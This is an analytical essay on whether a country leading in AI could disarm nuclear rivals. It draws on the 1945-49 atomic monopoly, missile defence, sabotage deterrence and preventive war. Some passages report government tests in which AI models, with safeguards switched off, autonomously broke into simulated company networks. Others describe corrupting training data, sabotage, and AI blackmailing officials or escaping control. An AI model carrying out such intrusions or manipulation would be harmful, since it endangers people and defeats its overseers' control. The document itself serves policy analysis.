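A leader might instead try to shoot down whatever the rival launched. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, which he describes as about 300 missiles, 99 per cent of them intercepted by Israel and its allies. But more than half of the weapons were slow drones. A defence that intercepted 99 per cent of 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through.

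Aschenbrenner replies that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. If each interceptor has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, firing two at each warhead stops 99 per cent of them and firing four stops 99.99 per cent. But if the radar mistakes a warhead for a decoy, extra interceptors don't help.

Building so many would also take time. American factories made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025. Starting from that rate, making 1,000 interceptors for each of 500 missiles would take almost ten years if output doubled every year, or just over a year if it doubled every month. Even these estimates are optimistic, because Patriots are designed to stop shorter-range missiles and are simpler than the interceptors that can stop intercontinental ones.

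The leader's best chance would be to combine a first strike with a defence against the surviving warheads. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 300 warheads would leave 15, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let through one or two. Combining them is far easier than making either one perfect, though even one warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

A rival has cheaper ways to respond than matching the defence. It could build missiles that change course at random, add decoys, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's country in advance. Fearon compares the last option to drug smuggling, which governments have failed to stop despite great efforts, and notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields.

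### Disabling command systems

Hacking a rival's command system to block launch orders would need no new factories, so it is the method best suited to a short lead.

The usual defence is an *air gap*, which means keeping a network physically separate from all others. Weisiger says AI would have no reliable way around one, but the Stuxnet worm got into the isolated network of an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a removable drive, and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them within months, which supports Fearon's argument that the damage from such attacks is usually temporary. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

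Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

### How much superintelligence would change

Many of these countermeasures are quick. A country can send more submarines to sea or scatter its launchers within days or weeks, and build decoys within months, but a new kind of missile or torpedo takes years. A leader that kept its progress secret would give the rival less warning, but a rival whose AI was only a few months behind could use it to design countermeasures.

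Weisiger sees a pattern of innovation and response in Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so a military that relied on AI would need a constant supply of replacements. He also argues that war involves gambles that intelligence can't remove. Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 succeeded partly because French and British commanders were slow to recognise it. If they had reacted sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army.

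Rendall and colleagues are less confident that people can judge what superintelligence could do. They suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They add that a threat that is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable.

Fearon replies to this kind of argument that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may attribute to AI any power that physics allows. He proposes some limits. For example, an AI couldn't predict an attack route that a general chose in private by tossing a coin, because it wouldn't have the information. But he concedes that deterrence could fail if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons.

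Fearon's case gets weaker the further ahead the leader is. His countermeasures look strong against a country whose AI is months ahead and whose weapons are mostly the ones it has now. They are less reassuring if the leader has had several years of very fast progress in research and manufacturing. Even then, the leader's government would have to believe its AI's forecast that a first strike would work. A cautious president might refuse to risk millions of lives on an untested plan, even if the AI really could disarm the rival.

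### Destroying a rival and disarming it

Several of the weapons Aschenbrenner describes, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms that threaten an opponent's leaders, would let a country do more damage but wouldn't protect it from retaliation. Nuclear powers can already do catastrophic damage to one another, so these weapons would add little to the leading country's power over a rival that could still strike back.

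North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear force can give. It has about 7 per cent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads. Yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore win even if it is weaker.

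Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a leader could still dominate most of the world's governments. It might also win limited wars against nuclear powers over places that matter less to those powers. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early. He guesses that AI would favour defenders once several countries had it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

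### The cyber gap between American and Chinese models

Testers can compare how well current AI models hack, though nobody can measure a lead in weapons that don't exist yet. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, a part of Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models reached the most serious stage of attack, running code of their choice on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

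UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on *The Last Ones*, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 completed 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

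These tests left out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The models started with access to the network, and its designers had planted a route for them to find. Nobody defended the network or penalised a model for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking.

The results suggest that the lead is larger in reliability than in time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, in April, and Kimi K3 completed it once about three months later. According to The Decoder, an earlier analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. But AISI warned that its finding was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the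 large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The hardest simulated network

In December 2026 the British institute published results from a much harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted route. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results for three OpenAI models:

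| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen models do in its earlier simulations. As before, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

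OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra less than three months apart, so a lead of a few months can separate a model that always fails on the simulated network from one that always succeeds. Other tests show a smaller difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent. Neither solved any in the most difficult category. The simulated network results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't measure the gap with China.

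### From hacking a company to fighting a war

Switching off the models' safeguards made the tests more relevant to war, since a government at war could do the same with its country's best models. But the lack of defenders made the tests less relevant, because a military network has people watching for intruders. The most important parts of a nuclear command system may also have no outside connection. Breaking into a network is also easier than keeping it out of action for long enough to win a war. Weisiger notes that cyberattacks haven't disabled Ukraine, though Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons.

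The country with the best AI would also be vulnerable to cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap open models to exploit familiar weaknesses. A follower with a model as good as Kimi K3 could therefore do a lot of damage to poorly protected companies in the leading country, even if it couldn't break into the best-defended networks. An official at the same agency warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

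A cyber lead would probably matter most in the opening hours or days of a conventional war, before the victim could repair its systems. Fearon thinks a country could gain a large but perhaps brief advantage if its AI removed every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors. He thinks both sides might be slightly less willing to attack if neither could be sure its networks were free of intruders, since any complicated operation could fail without warning.

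## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The closest precedent for a country with a decisive lead in AI is the United States between July 1945 and August 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. People often cite this case as evidence that a technological monopoly is worth little. How well it supports that conclusion depends on whether the United States gained so little because it was too weak to do more or because it chose not to.

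### Few bombs and few people ready to use them

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the period. The table sets the US Department of Energy's official figures beside the number of bombs that planners or commanders thought a war with the Soviet Union would take:

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs built that year | Bombs thought necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 196 |
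| 1947 | 13 | 4 | about 400 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | at least 200 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 133 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 220 |

The planners who asked for 196 bombs in early 1946 didn't know how few there were. When General Curtis LeMay asked for the number in 1947, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, replied that he made himself forget it. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile that year, and that a witness recalled he "looked grim and gray". Groves had been struggling to keep production going after the war, and technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium.

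Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the bombs. The air force had 22 in early 1946, still had only enough for one bomb group in the spring of 1948, and had more than 120 by January 1949. Most Soviet targets were too far from the United States for a return flight, so the bombers would have needed bases in places such as Britain and Okinawa.

Trained people were even scarcer. In January 1948 the air force had six trained atomic crews. A team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb, and when tension rose over Berlin that March, the only such team was in the Pacific preparing for nuclear tests. Working without a break, the team would have needed 100 days to assemble the 50 bombs in that year's stockpile.

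The crews of Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out the attack, weren't very good, either. Charles Lindbergh inspected them for the air force in 1948 and reported that their average pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. After LeMay took over the command, he ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, and not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

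American intelligence on the Soviet Union was also too thin for detailed targeting. The war plans of 1946 named cities but included no detailed analysis of targets inside them. Planners did not produce a detailed list until early 1949, for the plan called Trojan. A year later, a Pentagon study group still found "grave deficiencies" in what the United States knew about the Soviet Union.

### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

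American planners assumed that a war would begin with a Soviet invasion. By one estimate in 1946, the Soviet Union and its satellites could field 197 divisions against 17 on the Western side. Under the plans, American and allied troops would abandon most of continental Europe while bombers attacked Soviet cities, and the war would continue for years. General Dwight Eisenhower admitted to a presidential commission that there was still no approved plan in 1947.

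Trojan called for 133 atomic bombs on 70 cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The military chiefs asked six officers, two from each service, to work out what this would do. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They estimated that the attack would:

- kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million
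- cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently
- damage oil refineries especially badly, so that all the Soviet armed forces would soon be critically short of fuel

Yet the bombing "would not, per se, bring about capitulation". It would confirm to most Soviet people what their government said about its foreign enemies and make them more willing to fight. It also would not seriously slow the first Soviet advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost more than 20 million people.

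The Harmon committee still considered the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought that using it early would greatly reduce casualties among other Allied forces. An atomic offensive would have helped the United States win a long war, though it probably wouldn't have brought a quick victory.

These estimates were partly guesswork, and the armed services had a stake in them. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, protested that the report understated the damage, while the head of the navy was delighted with it. A staff study in December 1948 had put the loss of industrial output at more than 50 per cent. But in early 1950 the Pentagon study group estimated that, under a later plan, only 70 to 85 per cent of the attacking aircraft would hit their targets. If the same share of Trojan's bombs had hit their targets and the damage had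 been proportionally lower, Soviet industry would have lost between 21 and 34 per cent of its capacity.

### How the monopoly ended

On 3 September 1949, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Laboratories traced the dust to a plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union had tested in Kazakhstan on 29 August. Truman's announcement of the discovery on 23 September probably surprised Stalin, who had wanted to keep the test secret and didn't know that the United States could detect it (Burr 2009).

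The test came earlier than most Americans had expected:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date of first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant | 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
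| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 1950–53 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest | probably mid-1953 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | unchanged | probably mid-1953 |

Bush and Conant, who directed American wartime science, came close to predicting when the monopoly would end. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, describes their forecast in its history of the Manhattan Project. The forecast was about a year too early counted from when they wrote it, but almost exactly right counted from August 1945, when Stalin put the Soviet programme on an emergency footing. Not everyone close to the project agreed. Scientists, industrialists and officers told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union would need between four and 20 years, according to a memorandum in the State Department's published records.

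Groves knew more about building atomic bombs than anyone, yet his forecasts were among the worst. The historian Michael Gordin finds in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer monopoly. Groves knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had seen how hard the plants were to build. American industrialists encouraged his doubts that the Soviets could build a bomb soon. Houghton (2014) quotes in *(W)Archives* a DuPont official who told him that the Soviets wouldn't "live long enough to build one of these things". The vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant for enriching uranium. That estimate may not have been far wrong, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and didn't need such a plant.

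The CIA also relied too heavily on its belief that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Its analysts estimated Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, so they missed deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes evidence the analysts had from early 1947 that a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Calcium of this purity was used to make uranium metal, and the United States produced only three to five tons of it a year. The shipments implied that the Soviets could make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme couldn't be that large.

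The predictions also went wrong because forecasters often didn't say whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America, and because some kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years" as the years passed. Gordin thinks agreement on that number gave people more confidence than the reasoning behind it deserved.

### What the spies supplied

Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. But Burr, taking the estimate from David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, writes that espionage saved the Soviet Union only "a year or two".

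Copying the American design saved the Soviets fairly little time because the design was only one part of the work. They still had to find uranium, some of it in ore containing only 1 or 2 per cent of the metal, and then build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. German scientists helped them make uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Soviet physicists had started on the theory during the war and could have designed a bomb themselves. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter than the copy and much more powerful.

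Groves was right that industry would be the hardest part of building a Soviet bomb, but he underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to create that industry. Stalin could take labour and materials from a hungry population, use prisoners, and remove factories from occupied countries. The Soviets also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began.

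Without spies, the monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951. Even an extra year or two would have mattered, because the American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to 299 in 1950 and 438 in 1951.

The United States also kept its lead after the monopoly ended. Burr reports that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb four years after the Americans did, but the gap between the two arsenals kept growing after that test.

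### The attempt to trade the monopoly for international control

Some American officials wanted to use the monopoly as a bargaining chip while it lasted. Bush and Conant had proposed sharing scientific information under an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory and plant. In September 1945 Stimson suggested approaching the Soviet Union directly, but the cabinet was unenthusiastic. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets, according to OSTI.

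In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a more ambitious scheme, an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous atomic plants. Bernard Baruch, Truman's delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, changed the plan before he presented it in June. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Liminal 1946* (2013) explains that Baruch wanted the penalties for violations settled in advance, and that the United States would keep its bombs for the time being. He also insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the original report, thought these changes would make the plan fail.

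The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs before countries agreed on inspections. Each side was asking the other to take the risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to admit inspectors and give up their programme while America still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required America to disarm without knowing what the Soviets were building. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year.

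A more generous offer probably wouldn't have succeeded, since Stalin had already ordered the development of a bomb and had little reason to trust an authority in which Western countries had a majority. Still, the monopoly didn't give the United States enough leverage to make him stop.

### Berlin and the value of atomic threats

The Soviet Union cut the road, rail and canal routes to West Berlin in June 1948, when it had no atomic bombs and the United States had about 50. Truman sent B-29s to Britain that couldn't carry atomic bombs, though newspapers assumed they could. The air force didn't send any that could until July 1949, two months after the blockade ended.

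An airlift defeated the blockade by bringing over two million tons of food, coal and other supplies into the city. The bombers may have made Stalin more careful, and Soviet forces never risked war by shooting down the transport aircraft. But the monopoly hadn't prevented the blockade, and Truman didn't threaten to use the bomb to end it.

Other apparent successes are also uncertain. Truman later said he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another country's behaviour, and found that threats by nuclear powers were no more successful than those by other countries. They argue that a threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to believe unless the stakes are enormous,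 because carrying it out would have such serious consequences for the country making it. However, very few of their cases come from the years of the monopoly, so the statistics are weak evidence about threats against an opponent that can't strike back with the same weapon.

The monopoly may have been more useful for deterrence. It helped the United States promise to defend Western Europe after sending most of its soldiers home. There is also some evidence that losing it mattered. Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South after the first Soviet atomic test, and Burr thinks the bomb emboldened him. But the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea must have encouraged him too. And if Stalin never intended to invade Western Europe, as the CIA thought likely at the time, the bomb did not prevent an invasion.

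Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) suggests that usable forces mattered more than the monopoly. He argues that American leaders avoided a wider confrontation in 1950 and 1951, when they felt unready for a general war, and became bolder as rearmament took effect. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, but the American arsenal was several times larger than it had been in 1949.

### The case for preventive war

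Some people argued that the United States should act before its monopoly ended. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. They reasoned that a war would be terrible, but that a later one with nuclear weapons on both sides would be worse.

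The government never adopted the idea. George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats this as a puzzle and considers several explanations, including moral objections and the limits of the arsenal. All of them probably contributed:

- **The attack might have failed.** Soviet troops could have occupied Western Europe in reply, and the bombing would not have made Moscow surrender.
- **The targets were uncertain.** The CIA knew of some atomic sites, such as Elektrostal, but analysts who were so wrong about Soviet uranium could hardly have been sure of finding every plant.
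- **Nobody had settled what victory would mean.** In November 1947 Vandenberg complained that planners didn't know whether they were supposed to destroy Soviet industry, the army, the Communist Party or the Russian people.
- **There seemed to be plenty of time.** Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to start a war in 1948.
- **Many Americans would have thought it wrong.**

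The fullest official answer to whether the United States should launch a surprise attack came in April 1950, after the monopoly had ended. NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, rejected the idea partly because an attack probably wouldn't defeat the Soviet Union and partly because it would be "repugnant to many Americans". That September, the air force suspended the head of its Air War College after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

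Military weakness and moral objections both discouraged an attack, so it's hard to know how much either mattered alone. A president with 800 bombs and good maps might still have refused to attack, but no president was in that position between 1945 and 1949.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

The atomic monopoly looks at first like strong evidence that an AI lead would be brief and hard to use. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, even though it was poorer, had recently been devastated by war, and faced near-total American control of known uranium. It did so with the help of stolen information, and years sooner than American intelligence expected.

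But four years is a long time in AI, where Chinese developers have recently matched leading American models within about nine months. The United States spent most of its four years turning a working bomb into a force that could fight a war. If an AI leader also needed new factories, aircraft and trained crews, a nine-month lead would run out long before it had them. This is probably the most useful lesson of the case, though it applies much less to software. A developer can run many copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training, whereas the United States had to build each bomb separately.

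The comparison also leaves out the feedback loop that might make an AI lead grow, in which AI systems help design better ones. Even without such a loop, the American stockpile rose from 13 bombs in 1947 to 170 in 1949, when the monopoly ended, doubling about every six and a half months. If the Soviet Union had not built a bomb until 1953, as the CIA predicted, the United States might have had well over 800 by then while its rival had none. It might also have built fewer, since the Soviet test and the Korean War were among the reasons it expanded production. The case therefore shows that an immature monopoly gave its holder little control over a determined rival, but not what a mature one would have done.

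Theft might matter more for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a bomb design, but they still needed years to make the plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model is a finished product.

Before Stalin had a bomb, he could punish an American attack by sending his army to overrun Western Europe. China and Russia now have nuclear weapons, so an AI leader that wanted to dominate them would face much more dangerous retaliation than Truman did.

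American restraint is the least reliable part of the precedent, because Truman's decisions reflected his own views, public opinion and a belief that the monopoly would last. Another government might choose differently, especially if its AI gave it a better chance of winning quickly or if it thought its lead was about to disappear.

AI forecasters have some advantages over those who misjudged the Soviet programme. Chinese companies publish their models and outsiders can test them, while the Soviet programme was almost completely hidden. But as Gordin points out, forecasters in the 1940s had to judge one rival building one known device, whereas people forecasting AGI must follow many secretive organisations and don't agree on what they are predicting. Groves and the CIA also made a mistake that an AI leader could easily repeat. They were right that the uranium shortage slowed the Soviet programme,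 but they relied on it so heavily that they dismissed evidence that the Soviets were getting around it. American officials who rely on a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back would need to look hard for signs that it was no longer working.

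## What rivals and governments would do as one developer pulled ahead

The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic monopoly by building its own bomb, which it tested four years after the first American one. A country that fell behind in AI might not have that long to catch up, so it would have more reason to try to stop the leading developer. That developer's own government might also intervene, and a few people inside the winning company or state could try to keep the advantage for themselves.

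### Why a rival would act early

Suppose the United States is a year away from an AI that could disarm China. China can threaten to use its nuclear weapons during that year, but would lose that ability once the AI disarmed it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) infer that any attack on the American project would have to come before the AI was finished. If China could still deter the United States afterwards, the advantage wouldn't have been decisive.

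The United States could promise never to use the AI against China, but nothing would force the country to keep its promise once it was strong enough to break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country can't make such a promise credible.

Political leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to how they would respond than whether those beliefs are correct. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises a RAND study of preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The study finds that such attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The case for racing to build AGI rests on the same beliefs, so a government that makes this case in public also gives its rivals a reason to attack.

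### Ways to stop a leader

A rival has several options, and they differ in what it would need to know and what it would risk:

| Action | What the rival must know | What it can reach | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Which training run matters and how to get at it | Code, data, chips, employees | Discovery, or damage the leader soon repairs |
| Open cyberattack | When the leader is getting close | Data centres and the power plants that supply them | Retaliation in kind |
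| Military strike | Where the important chips are | Buildings above ground | War between nuclear powers |
| Trade embargo | Which imports the leader can't replace | Supplies for future chips, drones and robots | Its own lost trade |
| Coalition | Which countries fear the leader more than they want its AI | Markets, supplies and pooled research | Members that change sides |

Covert sabotage is the easiest response to deny. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hackers could corrupt a model's training data or make its chips fail more often, and that a rival could bribe or blackmail employees to do the same. Training runs go wrong unpredictably even without interference, so the leader's engineers might mistake the damage for an ordinary bug. But the saboteur would also struggle to tell whether the attack had worked. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could leave one side unaware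 that its systems were already compromised, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

Sabotage also has to delay the leader for a long time. A follower eight months behind must stop the leader for eight months just to draw level. If an attack delays the leader by two months, the leader still has a six-month lead, and the next attack will probably be harder because the leader will have improved its security.

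Missiles could do more lasting damage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. However, a strike wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge, so the leader could carry on with whatever chips it had left.

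China could also disrupt the leader's supply of new chips, a large share of which come from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A blockade of Taiwan wouldn't affect chips already running in American data centres, though, so it would slow the leader more over years than over months.

An embargo on rare earth metals could seriously hurt a leader that needed to build millions of robots or drones, but it would do little to stop one that was still improving its software. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers use in magnets for motors. When it began to require export licences for several of them in April 2025, some car factories abroad had to stop production within weeks.

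A coalition led by China would struggle to catch up through joint research, because the United States has far more AI compute than China. The coalition could put more pressure on the United States by refusing to trade with it. But the United States could offer individual members access to its AI if they left, and each member would want the others to bear the cost of the embargo. The countries best able to hurt the United States are probably allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which supply chipmaking equipment but have less reason than China to fear American dominance.

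### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain a strategic monopoly through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Rivals would have reason to act even if they doubted that the project would succeed, because an AI that escaped its makers' control would endanger everyone.

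Hendrycks and colleagues propose a series of escalating responses to a rival's lead. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and after that to physical attacks on data centres or power plants. The most severe responses are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They argue that the threat of sabotage already acts as a deterrent, because sabotage is so much easier than defence.

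Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the standoff more stable. States would explain in advance how they might escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. An AI might do the inspecting and report only whether the site had complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and hope it would give states time to develop ways of checking on one another.

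### Objections to the proposal

The political scientists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published the most detailed criticism. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their main points. They doubt the threat of attack because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against missiles than against cyberattacks, and a project that depended on a few giant data centres would offer far fewer targets.

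They also see no clear point at which a state should attack. For example, nobody can say how much of its AI research a rival would have to automate before an attack on its data centres made sense. A state that waited for certainty might act too late. Mazarr adds that whoever reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent one, so the threat of attack might encourage a leader to speed up.

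The three expect each side to watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and to misread what it sees. Mazarr argues that the Cold War comparison is backwards, because Cold War deterrence rested on each superpower's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first.

Other critics focus on whether the proposal meets the conditions for deterrence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for changes so that it would meet them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as the proposal requires. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds.

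The evidence is mixed on whether rivals would recognize that one developer was pulling ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that American AI projects will be too poorly protected to keep China from following their technical progress. But it also notes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If so, the Chinese government might underestimate an American project even if its spies obtained accurate information about it.

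Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they feared for their survival, so governments can only choose whether to put rules around the danger. This answers the charge that the proposal creates the instability, but it leaves open when a government should attack.

The two sides give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable so that no state can safely rush to build superintelligence. The RAND study that Clark summarises recommends spreading them out, hardening them and building spare capacity, which would make a preventive attack less tempting. Mazarr also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise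 favours resilience over either racing or slowing AI down.

Which advice is better depends on how fast a lead would grow. Protecting data centres prevents a pointless war if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. But it would remove rivals' last means of stopping a leader that could go from a small lead to overwhelming power within months.

### How likely a preventive attack is

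In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely. They think it is more likely if a country is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent a rival from gaining one. A country that already had AGI might have better weapons and a clearer idea of what it stood to lose. Groves and Russell wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly in much the same way.

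According to Clark, the related RAND study considers how large and fast the expected shift in power is, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. A country that attacked a nuclear power's data centres would stand to lose a lot, and the attack might not work well. It would be attractive only if the expected shift in power were enormous.

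Few governments currently seem to expect the first developer to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power to stop an apparently harmless activity. Mazarr writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

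These are good reasons to think an attack is unlikely now, but they could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be more likely to run such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which lagging countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because the players had already accepted that AI could transform the world.

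### The home government

A company might survive foreign rivals and still lose control of its AI to its own government. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. The government did this under existing law, without buying the company or seizing its data centres.

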